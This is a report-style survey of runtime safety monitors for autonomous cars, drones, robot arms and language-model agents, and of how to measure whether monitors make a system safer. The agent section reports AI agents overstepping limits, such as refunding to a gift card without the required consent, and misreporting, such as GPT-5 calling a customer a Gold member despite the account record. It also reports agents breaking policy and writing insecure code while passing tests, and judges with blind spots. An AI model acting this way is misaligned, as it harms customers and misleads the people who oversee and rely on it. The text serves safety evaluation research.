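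Monitors can also check a whole planned path. *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation* (Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević) describes a monitor that processes the sensor data separately from the controller, calculates the free space around the car, and accepts a path only if it lies entirely within that space. The monitor's perception software is meant to be simpler than the controller's, so the monitor may draw a larger box around an obstacle and reject a safe path.

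Mehmed and colleagues reduce these false alarms by sending the monitor's free space to the controller, which then plans its path only through areas that both have marked as free. If the monitor wrongly marks an area as free, the controller still avoids it unless its own calculation also marks it as free. They proved that a simplified model of this design produces no false alarms under their assumptions. However, the car may take a less comfortable path. Their work does not address paths that the monitor wrongly accepts.

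An action monitor misses any harm that its rule doesn't cover. Neither the following-distance rule nor a check for free space ahead would have detected the woman trapped under the Cruise robotaxi.

### Context monitors

Driver assistance in some Tesla cars disengaged behind a truck carrying traffic lights, which human drivers know don't apply to them. Other Teslas braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. In *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023) call such unusual combinations of familiar objects "semantic anomalies" and present a monitor to detect them.

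The researchers recreated both situations in a driving simulator and added scenes with strange objects, such as an elephant in the next lane. Twice a second, a program described the camera image in words, and an early OpenAI language model assessed whether anything in the description could confuse the car. In the simulation, the misleading signs and lights made the car stop in unsafe places, such as the middle of an intersection.

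The monitor detected 92% of the 50 anomalies, including 84% of the traffic lights on trucks. It also raised false alarms in 22% of ordinary observations, and in 46% of those on routes with ordinary traffic lights. A confidence-based monitor found 30% of the anomalies, and one based on the Mahalanobis distance found 48%.

The 92% detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because a single alarm while an anomaly was in view counted as a detection. If an anomaly stays in view for five seconds, a monitor that raises alarms at random in 22% of observations will also "detect" it 92% of the time. A second test provides better evidence. When the researchers gave the language model error-free descriptions, it detected all 50 anomalies with 8% false alarms. Random alarms at that rate would detect only about 57%.

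The language model caught only 9% of ordinary perception errors, compared with 80% for the confidence-based monitor at a similar rate of false alarms. A car may therefore need both kinds of monitor.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) tested newer models on the same simulated scenes. GPT-4V, which can process images directly, detected 89% of the anomalies with 10% false alarms when it reasoned step by step. Without this reasoning, it detected 97%, but with 27% false alarms.

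They also tried a faster method that doesn't generate any text. A language model converts the description of each scene into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that scenes with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two embeddings a and b is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In its simplest form, the monitor finds the most similar scene in a store of ordinary ones and raises an alarm if even that similarity is too low. With error-free descriptions, the best version detected 95% of the anomalies with 5% false alarms.

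A version that used images instead of descriptions did almost as well at first. But its false alarms rose from 5% to 57% when the researchers stored only scenes from routes without anomalies, because it began flagging streets just for looking new, a weakness it shares with other input monitors.

Speed is the other difficulty. The embedding method could run about 20 times a second on a small onboard computer, but GPT-4 took 19 seconds on average to reason about a scene. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers more than 280 metres in that time. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) cut the time per check from about 25 seconds to half a second by compressing a model for images and text and speeding up its calculations. However, a model compressed in a different way worked well on still images but detected only 10.6% of anomalies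 in video. Developers therefore have to test the exact version that will run in the car.

*Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025), which gives the real example of a car mistaking the moon for a traffic light, also found simple prompting unreliable. It proposes a more structured reasoning process and trains a smaller model on that process's checked results.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest test, which checks the car's action as well as the scene. A model first receives only the beginning of a video and predicts whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait. It then receives a description of how the car moved and raises an alarm if the movement doesn't match the prediction. For example, it should raise an alarm if the car drives over a fire hose in use, but not if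 the car drives past a picture of a stop sign.

On 235 computer-generated videos, including some of traffic lights carried as cargo, the method was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% when the same model judged the whole video in one step. In a variant where people had marked the moment of decision, it caught 65 of 70 needless reactions but only 19 of 40 cases in which the car ignored a real hazard, which are generally more dangerous.

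This variant typically took 47 seconds per video on a data-centre chip, far too long to prevent a crash. It could still help developers search recorded driving for decisions that looked correct but were unsafe.

### Making the controller prove that an action is safe

Chow and colleagues want a monitor to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent accidents across a wide range of normal conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor for cars can't meet all three requirements, because the last two require sophisticated perception, which is too complex to verify. In snow, for instance, a simple lidar monitor that reacts to small groups of nearby reflections will brake for snowflakes, but one that ignores such groups may miss a motorcycle.

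Their alternative, certified control, requires the controller to supply evidence that its proposed action is safe. The monitor only checks this evidence, which is much easier than finding it. To drive straight ahead, the controller selects lidar points that show where the laser beams travelled without hitting anything nearby. The lidar signs its data cryptographically, so faulty software can't forge points. The monitor then checks that the points lie beyond the car's stopping distance, cover the whole lane and leave no gap wide enough to hide an obstacle.

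The researchers tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow. The controller removed the points that came from confetti, and the remaining points still covered the lane, so the monitor let the car drive. The researchers then made the controller wrongly treat thin plastic cables, which represented fallen branches, as snow. Removing the points that came from the cables left a gap in the lane's coverage, so the monitor blocked the action. The monitor needed 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the controller's part of the task.

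Under certified control, the car can't proceed until the controller shows that the space is clear. Some perception errors that would let the car proceed under a conventional monitor, such as missing an obstacle, therefore stop it instead.

The monitor can't distinguish a paper bag from a fallen rock when both leave the same gap in the lidar points, so it would stop the car for either. The density of the points also limits which obstacles the monitor can rule out. With one setting, it can rule out obstacles at least 3.5 centimetres wide at a distance of 3.7 metres, but only those at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. At 96 metres, it could therefore rule out a car but not a motorcycle. Halving the permitted gaps would halve these widths but require about twice as many points.

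Evidence about lane markings is weaker still, because their meaning depends on convention. The researchers' monitor checks that the proposed lane lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. A band of sunlight on a concrete barrier might pass these checks, so the researchers added a lidar check that the lines lie on the ground. In a test, the monitor correctly rejected a line of tape on a raised platform. But it had to rely on the controller's own calculation of where the ground was.

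### Simple guards and their need for perception

Bloomfield and Rushby make the broader case for simple monitors, which they call guards. Testing alone can't show that a critical system is reliable enough, so engineers also need to understand how it works. They can't yet do this for large neural networks, but they can instead trust a conventional guard that is simple enough to understand and verify.

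A monitor works well if it can measure danger directly. If a drone is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace, for example, an ordinary navigation system can check its position and turn it back at the boundary. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a monitor possible, such as by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own closed track.

A taxi in city traffic is much harder to guard. To check whether an action endangers a pedestrian, the guard needs the pedestrian's location, and finding people in sensor data generally requires machine learning. If the guard uses the main system's list of objects, it will miss every pedestrian that the main system missed. Giving the guard separate perception software can help, but engineers may not be able to verify that software either.

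Bloomfield and Rushby consider whether a main system and a different system that guards it could be safe together even if neither is safe enough alone. If each fails once in 10,000 demands and the failures are independent, both will fail once in 100 million demands. But some situations are difficult for any perception system, so the failures may not be independent. If the guard fails in one of every ten cases where the main system fails, both will fail once in 100,000 demands, a thousand times as often. Testing can't rule this out, as Butler and Finelli found for conventional software.

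A simple emergency braking system doesn't rely on learned perception, but it covers only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, most of which are not simple forward collisions. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which emergency braking systems had some effect on rear-end collisions but none on side collisions at intersections.

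The proposed solution combines several layers, as nuclear power stations do. An ordinary control system runs the plant, a second system keeps it within safe limits, and a third shuts it down if the others fail. In a car, the second layer could use different learned perception software to look for danger, and the third would be a conventional emergency brake. The second layer would rarely be reliable enough to trust alone, but it would reduce how often the car needs the crude emergency brake.

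For example, the main system might identify an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepare to drive over it. The emergency brake, which can't recognise boxes, would stop the car abruptly at the last moment. The second layer could treat the box as an unknown obstacle and change lanes early. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several emergency guards for different conditions, such as one for dense traffic and another for motorways. Another component would have to select the right guard reliably.

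This design is sensible, but engineers can strongly assure safety only against the dangers that the final layer detects and prevents. If a simple braking system can't detect a pedestrian in time, the pedestrian's safety still depends on learned software.

### Choosing a safe response

Even a correct alarm can lead to an accident if the response is wrong. Suppose a taxi travelling at 15 metres per second brakes at 5 metres per second squared, with a van 10 metres behind at the same speed. If the van's driver takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard, the van will hit the taxi while moving 5 metres per second faster than it.

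If the taxi first brakes at only 2 metres per second squared, the same driver can keep more than 8 metres away. The gentle braking also gives the monitor time to check the alarm. But if the obstacle is real, one second of gentle braking before hard braking adds about 8 metres to the taxi's stopping distance. The best response depends on how likely the alarm is to be correct, how close the obstacle is and what is behind the taxi, so the monitor may need to check behind as well as ahead.

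The right response also depends on what the obstacle is. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser alone can't tell the two apart, and stopping for everything would make the car much less useful. Handing control to a person is not a dependable alternative, because people lose concentration when they watch an automated system for long periods.

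The main controller must also take the monitor's responses into account. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a safe manoeuvre can still trigger the emergency brake, so the controller has to choose a different one, even if it is otherwise less suitable. Designers of a fleet also have to consider many cars responding at once. In the San Francisco blackout, hundreds of cars stopped as a precaution and together blocked traffic.

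A slow monitor may also give its answer too late for a safe response. Sinha and colleagues therefore plan several escape routes in advance. When the fast monitor detects something unusual, their simulated delivery drone follows a path from which it can still reach any of its emergency landing areas, and usually slows down. Meanwhile, the slow monitor, a language model, decides whether the drone should continue or divert, and where to.

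In 500 simulated scenarios, the drone always reached the landing area that the language model chose when its escape routes allowed for the model's delay. It succeeded in only 23% of cases when it planned escape routes but ignored the delay, and in 15% when it began planning after the model had identified a danger. The method guarantees an escape only if the model answers within a set time, which was 1.5 seconds in this simulation. On the real drone's computer, GPT-3.5 took about 3 seconds and GPT-4 about 19, so designers would have to allow for a much longer delay. A drone can often hover while it waits, but a car that stops on a motorway to wait creates a new hazard.

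## Measuring whether a monitor makes the system safer

A monitor can catch most of a neural network's errors and still prevent few accidents. Many errors are harmless, some alarms come too late, and the response to an alarm can cause harm. Testers have to compare the whole system with and without the monitor to find out whether it makes the system safer.

### Three measures

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this comparison. Testers give each course of events a safety score S, which is low if it includes a collision, and a mission score M, which rises as the system gets on with its task. They then average the differences over many situations, weighted by how often each occurs in operation:

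```
safety gain       = average of (S with the monitor − S without it)
residual hazard   = average of (S with perfect perception − S with the monitor)
availability cost = average of (M without the monitor − M with it)
```

The safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and the residual hazard is the hazard that remains. Their sum is the hazard of the system without the monitor.

The researchers use perfect perception as the ideal because they assume that the rest of the system acts safely whenever its perception is right. The residual hazard therefore doesn't include cases where a taxi perceives everything correctly but still blocks a fire engine.

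Testers who have only a set of labelled images can't tell what would have happened next, so they often score each image separately. They deduct a point of safety if the network is wrong and the monitor stays silent, and a point of availability if the network is right and the monitor raises an alarm. With n images, the measures become

```
safety gain       = errors caught / n
residual hazard   = errors missed / n
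availability cost = false alarms / n
```

Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 images, and the monitor flags 70 of the misclassified images and 90 of the 900 correctly classified ones. The gain is 0.07, the residual hazard 0.03 and the cost 0.09. Dividing the gain and the residual hazard by the share of wrong answers (0.1) gives the monitor's recall (70%) and its missed-error rate (30%). Dividing the cost by the share of correct answers (0.9) gives its false-alarm rate (10%).

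Like average precision, these measures give every error the same weight. But Guerin and colleagues point out that mistaking a 30 speed limit sign for a 20 sign is much less serious than mistaking a stop sign for a 30 sign.

### A pedestrian between parked cars

Guerin and colleagues tested how much this simplification matters. In a driving simulator, a car is driving along a city street when a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars. An emergency braking system stops the car when the perception software detects a person in a critical area ahead. The monitor also stops the car if the camera image has too little contrast or if detected objects appear suddenly. The researchers ran the scenario 53 times, disturbing the images with smoke, sun flare, missing patches and other faults.

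| What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception errors detected | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents prevented | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors when scored image by image, and it raised false alarms on only 6.5% of the images. It prevented half of the car's accidents but cut the car's availability by 80%.

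The two losses differ so much because a single false alarm ends a run, which otherwise lasts up to 220 images. If each image had an independent 6.5% chance of a false alarm, the car would have a 95% chance of stopping within the first 44 images and losing at least 80% of the run. Real false alarms tend to cluster, so this is only a rough illustration.

Ending the run at the first alarm exaggerates how much the monitor disrupts driving, since a real car could continue after an alarm. The simulated car also stops instantly, which makes late alarms look more useful than they would be on a road. The accident figures come from a small sample. Without the monitor, the car had an accident in about eight runs, and the monitor prevented four of those accidents.

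Other monitors have done better when judged by what happened to the vehicle. Ferreira and colleagues describe a simulated aircraft that a neural network steers on the ground. Its monitors kept it on the runway in every test case where the network alone would have steered it off.

### Rejecting a safe landing site

Guerin and colleagues also studied a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. A neural network labels each part of a low-resolution camera image as road, building, tree and so on. The drone then picks the least hazardous circle that contains no roads or buildings. The monitor checks the candidate circles again at full resolution and rejects any in which it finds a road or building. If no candidate is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

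The researchers tested the monitor on 70 images and five disturbed versions of each, 420 in total. The monitor had a gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when they scored it on detecting unsafe candidate landing sites. When they scored it on the safety of the place where the drone landed, the gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212, so the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard. They left out availability because safety is all that matters in an emergency landing.

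The first score ignores false alarms, but rejecting a safe site can be dangerous if there is no other. In an invented example, the drone picks an unsafe site in 30 of 100 emergencies. The monitor rejects 24 of these sites, but also 10 of the 70 safe ones. In all 34 cases, no other candidate remains, so the drone uses its parachute, which brings it down safely half the time. The monitor therefore prevents 12 unsafe landings and causes 5. It detects 80% of the unsafe sites but reduces unsafe landings by only 23%. If it had wrongly rejected more than 24 safe sites, the safety gain would have been negative.

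### Comparing a monitor with random alarms

A high safety gain, like a high detection rate for a context monitor, means little until testers compare it with the gain from random alarms on the same share of images.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applied the three measures to software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The software made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 computer-generated images. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the intended range, another checked image properties such as brightness, and a third checked for unusual values inside the neural network. The last column below is calculated from the paper's results.

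| Monitor | Safety gain | Availability cost | Gain from equally frequent random alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 0.046 | 0.159 | 0.041 |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.150 | 0.039 |
| Values inside the network | 0.040 | 0.066 | 0.021 |
| All three together | 0.097 | 0.311 | 0.082 |

Together, the monitors caught about half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. The first two were hardly better than chance on these images. The third caught almost twice as many errors as random alarms would have.

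The image monitor was more effective on images that the researchers had deliberately degraded, but this was partly because it rejected so many of them. On heavily blurred images, it caught every error by rejecting every image. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, use the same measures to test a "fuzzy" monitor. The monitor learns readable rules that link conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast to perception errors. It is fuzzy because an image can partly match a rule. They compared it with several other monitors on about 2,300 recorded driving images, counting first every missed object and then only hazardous misses, such as overlooking a stopped car ahead.

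| Monitor | What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | All misses | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 |
| Neural network | All misses | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 |
| Fuzzy | All misses | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 |
| Random | Hazardous misses | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |
| Neural network | Hazardous misses | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Fuzzy | Hazardous misses | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |

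The fuzzy monitor had the lowest safety gain in both comparisons and caught none of the hazardous misses, although the paper's abstract claims that it increases safety more than other monitors do. Its advantage is that it rarely interrupts the system. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to the small hazard remaining in the conditions they had selected as reliable, and a residual hazard of 0.005 does correspond to only about 11 images. The neural-network monitor caught 85% of the hazardous misses, but it raised alarms on 77% of the images, and with so few cases the difference between those rates could easily be chance.

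The gain and the residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor tested on the same images, but the table's totals for all misses are 0.396 for the random monitor, 0.475 for the neural network and 0.414 for the fuzzy monitor. Either the researchers tested the monitors on different images or some of the figures are wrong, so small differences between the monitors mean little.

Both studies scored single images, so they don't show how many accidents the monitors would prevent.

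### A safer controller in a less safe car

Guerin and colleagues warn that their measures describe a monitor only in combination with a particular model and operational design domain. But companies often retrain their controllers, and would like to keep using the same monitor and the same evidence that it works.

The attraction is easy to see. Monitor coverage is the share of the accidents a controller would cause alone that the monitor prevents, so

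crash rate with the monitor = controller's crash rate × (1 − coverage).

If a controller alone would crash once per 100,000 miles and the monitor has 99.9% coverage, together they would crash once per 100 million miles. Testers could measure the controller's crash rate in a few million miles. By the rule of three, 3,000 simulated hazards without a miss would establish the coverage. Testing the combination directly would take about 300 million miles without a crash. If coverage never changed, testers would only have to repeat the controller test after each update.

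In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) show that coverage can change a great deal. They saved a neural-network controller at five stages of its training and paired each version with the same monitor, a conventional program that detects obstacles with lidar and brakes when the car gets too close to one. They created 2,400 simulated scenarios by combining 150 trips with four levels of traffic and four random variations.

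Each controller first drove every scenario alone. The researchers then replayed the recorded runs with the monitor, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the same hazard. With twice the usual number of vehicles on the road, they obtained these results:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
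|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.278 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.213 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the controller's own crash rate fell by 26%, from 0.69 to 0.51, but the share of those crashes that the monitor missed rose from 25% to 40%. The crash rate with the monitor is the product of these two numbers, so it rose by 18%, from 0.173 to 0.204. For the car to be at least as safe as it was at stage 2, the monitor would have had to keep catching more than 66% of the controller's crashes.

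The crash rate with the monitor also rose between these stages at the other three traffic levels, by 4% to 14%. The stage 5 car was still safer than the stage 1 car at every level.

Training had removed many of the failures that the monitor could catch and left those it couldn't. If, for example, the monitor prevented 90% of "easy" crashes and 30% of "hard" ones, the figures above would mean that easy crashes fell from 0.52 to 0.26 per kilometre, while hard ones rose from 0.17 to 0.26.

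The removal of easy crashes explains the lower coverage but not the rise in hard crashes. If training had only removed failures, the crash rate with the monitor could not have risen. The stage 5 controller may have learned new dangerous behaviors. Because each run ended at the first crash, it may also have got past early hazards and reached harder situations later in the trip. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

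The simulated car was also far from roadworthy. Even at stage 5, it crashed about once every two kilometres without the monitor. The researchers trained only one controller and reported no margins of error. Each traffic level had 600 scenarios, so the drop in coverage is too large to be chance. An 18% rise in crashes at a single level could be due to chance, but this is less likely because crashes rose at all four levels.

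The monitor couldn't cause crashes because Terrosi and colleagues let it brake only when a crash was imminent. It raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation steps, or two to six steps a minute. In real traffic, braking at these false alarms could cause rear-end collisions. A controller could also become safer when driving without the monitor by learning bold manoeuvres that repeatedly trigger the emergency brake. Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that a better controller can make a car less safe, but they don't claim to show how often this happens.

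### Why old coverage can't be reused

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, had explained the underlying problem more than a decade earlier. In simplified form, let r_k be the rate at which the controller alone would crash in situations of type k, and c_k the share of those crashes that the monitor prevents. Then

coverage = Σ r_k c_k / Σ r_k.

If the failure types are narrow enough, the values of c_k depend only on the monitor, but the weights r_k depend on the controller. Retraining the controller changes the weights and therefore the coverage, even if the monitor stays the same. If the monitor always catches some types of failure and never catches others, its coverage can move anywhere between 0 and 100%. Testers who reuse the old coverage figure assume that this average has stayed the same although its weights have changed.

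In the driving experiment, this assumption would have made the predicted crash rate 39% too low. Based on the coverage measured at stage 2, the stage 5 controller's predicted rate was 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four traffic levels. Its actual rate was 0.174.

According to Popov and Strigini, a change to the controller is certain to make the whole system safer only if it corrects some failures without creating new ones. Fixing a common bug that the monitor always catches makes the system less safe if the fix introduces a rare bug that the monitor misses.

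Testers can also miscalculate coverage when they average it over different conditions. Suppose a car makes half of its trips in town and half on motorways. The controller alone would crash on 1 in 100 town trips and 1 in 10,000 motorway trips, and the monitor prevents 50% of the crashes in town and 99% of those on motorways. A tester who weights these two percentages by the number of trips gets a coverage of 74.5% and predicts one crash in about 780 trips. But nearly all of the controller's crashes would happen in town, so the true coverage is about 50%, and the car will crash about once in 400 trips.

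Artificial faults raise the same difficulty. Engineers can test how a computer copes with cosmic radiation by exposing it to stronger radiation of the same kind, which produces the same mix of faults more quickly. But nobody knows whether software bugs invented for a test resemble real ones, so coverage measured with them may not apply in operation. The smoke and sun flare in the pedestrian experiment have a similar weakness, because the researchers chose how often each occurred.

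### A robot arm that became harder to check

No published study appears to have repeated the driving experiment with a better controller. However, *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in a simulated robot arm that puts a cube in a tray. An AI model that handles images and text judges from the final camera image whether the arm succeeded. In a common failure called a "hover", the arm stops while still gripping the cube above the tray floor.

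The researchers trained the arm's controller only on successes that the simulator had confirmed. The judge had no influence on the training, so the controller could not have learned to deceive it.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of hovers that the judge accepted | 31.1% | 50.0% |
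| Undetected hovers among all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The share of hovers that the judge missed grew by a factor of 1.6, just as the share of missed crashes had in the driving experiment. But hovers became one-ninth as common, so undetected hovers still fell by more than 80%. Lower coverage therefore makes a system worse only if the controller improves too little to offset this.

The judge's mistakes depended on the cube's height. The camera sits low, so the rim of the tray can hide the gap beneath a cube hovering just below rim level. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. Training raised the share of hovers that were below the rim from 31% to 53%. The researchers had recorded no blind spot in this setting because their original test images contained only hovers above the rim, and the judge caught them all.

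In another comparison, the researchers refitted the controller to all of its attempts, successful or not. The success rate stayed at about 67%, but undetected hovers rose from 5.0% to 7.2% of all attempts. A developer who checked only the success rate would have missed this increase.

The main result comes from one judge, one task and one camera position, and the controller followed a script with only a few adjustable settings. After training, only 175 hovers remained in 10,000 attempts. Guan and colleagues also designed this experiment after seeing earlier results, so it is not an independent confirmation.

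Their data nevertheless suggest a way to correct an old coverage figure. Before training, the judge accepted 86% of the hovers below the rim and 6% of the others. Weighting these rates by the share of the trained controller's hovers in each group predicts an acceptance rate of 48% after training. The actual rate was 49%, while the uncorrected figure was 31%.

This correction works only if testers know which features make a failure hard to detect. The researchers discovered the importance of the rim only after the judge began to miss hovers. Terrosi and colleagues recommend testing the controller and the monitor together after every change to the controller, which takes much longer than testing each separately.

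## Rare failures and unsafe successes in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that acts through software tools, such as functions that look up a booking, change it or pay a refund. As the controller, the model reads the conversation and earlier tool results at each step, then either replies or calls another tool. Its rules are usually written at the start of the conversation, and often nothing else stops the model from breaking them.

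### A refund without consent

In one test, a simulated airline customer asked an agent to move a business-class trip to the next day and downgrade it to economy. The new flights cost $2,580 less. The customer asked for the refund as a travel certificate and confirmed the change, but the airline's software rejected the certificate. The agent then put the money on the customer's gift card without asking, although the airline's policy required explicit confirmation before a financial transaction.

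The agent passed because the test compared only the final database entry with the expected one, which also had the refund on the gift card. According to the test's script, the customer would have accepted the gift card, but the agent never found this out. The agent also told the customer that the second flight left at 5 p.m. instead of 11 p.m. The database contained the right flight, so the test didn't detect this mistake either.

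In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) define a corrupt success as one where the agent completes the task but breaks a rule it had to follow. They measured how often this happens on τ-bench, a widely used set of customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. Three models attempted every task four times, with another language model playing the customer.

GPT-5 then checked whether the agent in each conversation followed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions. A successful conversation that failed any of these checks counted as corrupt.

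| Agent | Tasks | Success rate | Success rate without corrupt successes | Share of successes that were corrupt | Passed all four trials | Passed all four without corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Shop | 79% | 58% | 27% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Shop | 61% | 27% | 56% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Shop | 68% | 16% | 76% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% | 44% | 18% |
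| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% | 18% | 2% |

Mistral-Large-3 did better than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the shop tasks by the usual measure, but worse when corrupt successes were excluded. The last column is the most relevant for a company that handles the same kind of request every day. GPT-5 had a 58% pass rate on the shop tasks, so if the four trials were independent, it would have passed about 11% of the tasks all four times. It passed 24% all four times, so its failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

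Cao and colleagues also read all 131 airline conversations that the judge had marked as corrupt successes, and agreed with the judge on 124. GPT-5's most common fault was taking an action that the policy didn't allow. Kimi-K2-Thinking mostly misstated the policy, and Mistral-Large-3 often got data wrong, such as giving a total of $282 instead of $542.

In one conversation, a customer falsely told GPT-5 that they were a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up the account, which showed a regular membership, but still described the customer as a Gold member when it handed the case to a human colleague, who might then have granted compensation reserved for Gold members. GPT-5 passed the test because it had looked up the account and left the database unchanged.

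Not every corrupt success is this serious. An unanswered question counts as much as an unauthorised payment, so the rates show how often the test missed a breach of any kind, harmful or not. The benchmark also has faults. In one conversation, the customer accepted a new booking but ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent couldn't make the booking. The airline's policy permitted the booking, but the agent would have failed the test by making it, because the test allowed no change to the database.

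The judge's reliability is only partly known. In several checks, 89% to 95% of the violations it reported were real, but Cao and colleagues did not look for violations it had missed. GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents. If it overlooks mistakes as a judge that it also overlooks as an agent, its violation rate of 27% is too low.

All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may follow policies better. But a test that checks only the database will miss the remaining violations, whichever model it tests.

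### Testing an action in a harmless and a risky version of a task

Testers don't need a judge model if they can express the rules as code. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) uses pairs of office tasks, such as making a payment or giving someone access to an account. The two versions of a task differ in one fact. For example, the necessary approval exists in the harmless version but is missing in the risky one. The agent chooses an action once, and a program carries it out in both versions.

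| The agent's choice | Harmless version | Risky version |
|---|---|---|
| Check first, then act | Completes the task | Completes the task safely |
| Act directly | Completes the task | Breaks a rule |
| Do nothing | Doesn't complete the task | Breaks no rule, but doesn't complete the task |

In the harmless version, an agent that acts without checking gets the same result as one that checks first, which is another case of coincidental correctness. Testers can tell the two apart only in the risky version. But if they counted only broken rules, an agent that always did nothing would get a perfect score, so Zhu counts safe completion separately.

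The study used these tasks to measure how messages between agents affect safety. In teams of four, two specialists advised a coordinator, which wrote a recommendation for an executor running the same model. The executor received that recommendation, a neutral message in the same format, or no message. Zhu tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.

| Message to the executor | Completed the harmless version | Broke a rule in the risky version |
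|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's recommendation | 96.5% | 21.4% |
| Neutral text | 65.9% | 5.0% |
| None | 55.9% | 1.0% |

Testing only harmless versions would make the messages look like a clear improvement, while counting only violations would lead a team to remove them, which would be a mistake in some tasks. When only the coordinator knew how to look up the missing approval, its message raised safe completion from 14.6% to 88.7% and reduced violations from 10% to zero.

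The tasks are artificial, involve a single action and have had no independent human review, so the percentages don't show how often agents break rules in real offices.

### Code that works but is insecure

Much newer models also produce unsafe successes when they write software. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) removed the vulnerable code from 150 real cases and asked agents to write a replacement from a description that never mentioned security. Each case became three tasks, in which the agent had to write a function, a whole file or a larger part of the program, for a total of 450. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether it withstood an attack. For example, a program that imports documents may handle ordinary archives correctly but write files outside the intended folder when it opens a specially prepared one.

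The six agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 produced code that was both working and secure most often, but in only 25.1% of the tasks, and the other agents did so in 16.4% to 24.7%. So roughly two-thirds or more of each agent's working solutions were insecure. Agents that took more steps did not write more secure code.

This doesn't mean that most code written by agents is insecure, because Wu and colleagues chose places where programmers had already made a mistake, and favoured the harder cases. In each case, the original code had also passed the functional tests and failed the security test. The agents arguably did what the instructions asked, but somebody who asks for a document importer reasonably expects it to be secure without having to say so. As with the Cruise robotaxi, the requirement was missing from the specification.

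*SecureVibe* (2026) compared working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that Wu and colleagues tested. The secure solutions more often involved planning and testing aimed at the specific danger. Insecure attempts sometimes included general security measures that didn't address the vulnerability.

Agents can also make existing code less secure. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined cases in which an agent's code passed verification but was insecure. In 41 of them, about a quarter, the agent added a vulnerability that was not in the code it received. In another 10, it wrote a password or similar secret directly into the program.

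### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

Testers can measure corrupt success and insecure code with a few hundred tasks because both are common, but other failures are much rarer. Evaluations of language models typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while a deployed model may answer billions a day. If one query in 10 million triggers a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss the problem, but a billion queries will produce about 100 dangerous answers.

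*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, developed at Anthropic, that forecasts harmful answers from queries that did not produce any. The method relies on language models choosing their words partly at random, so that the same query can produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer.

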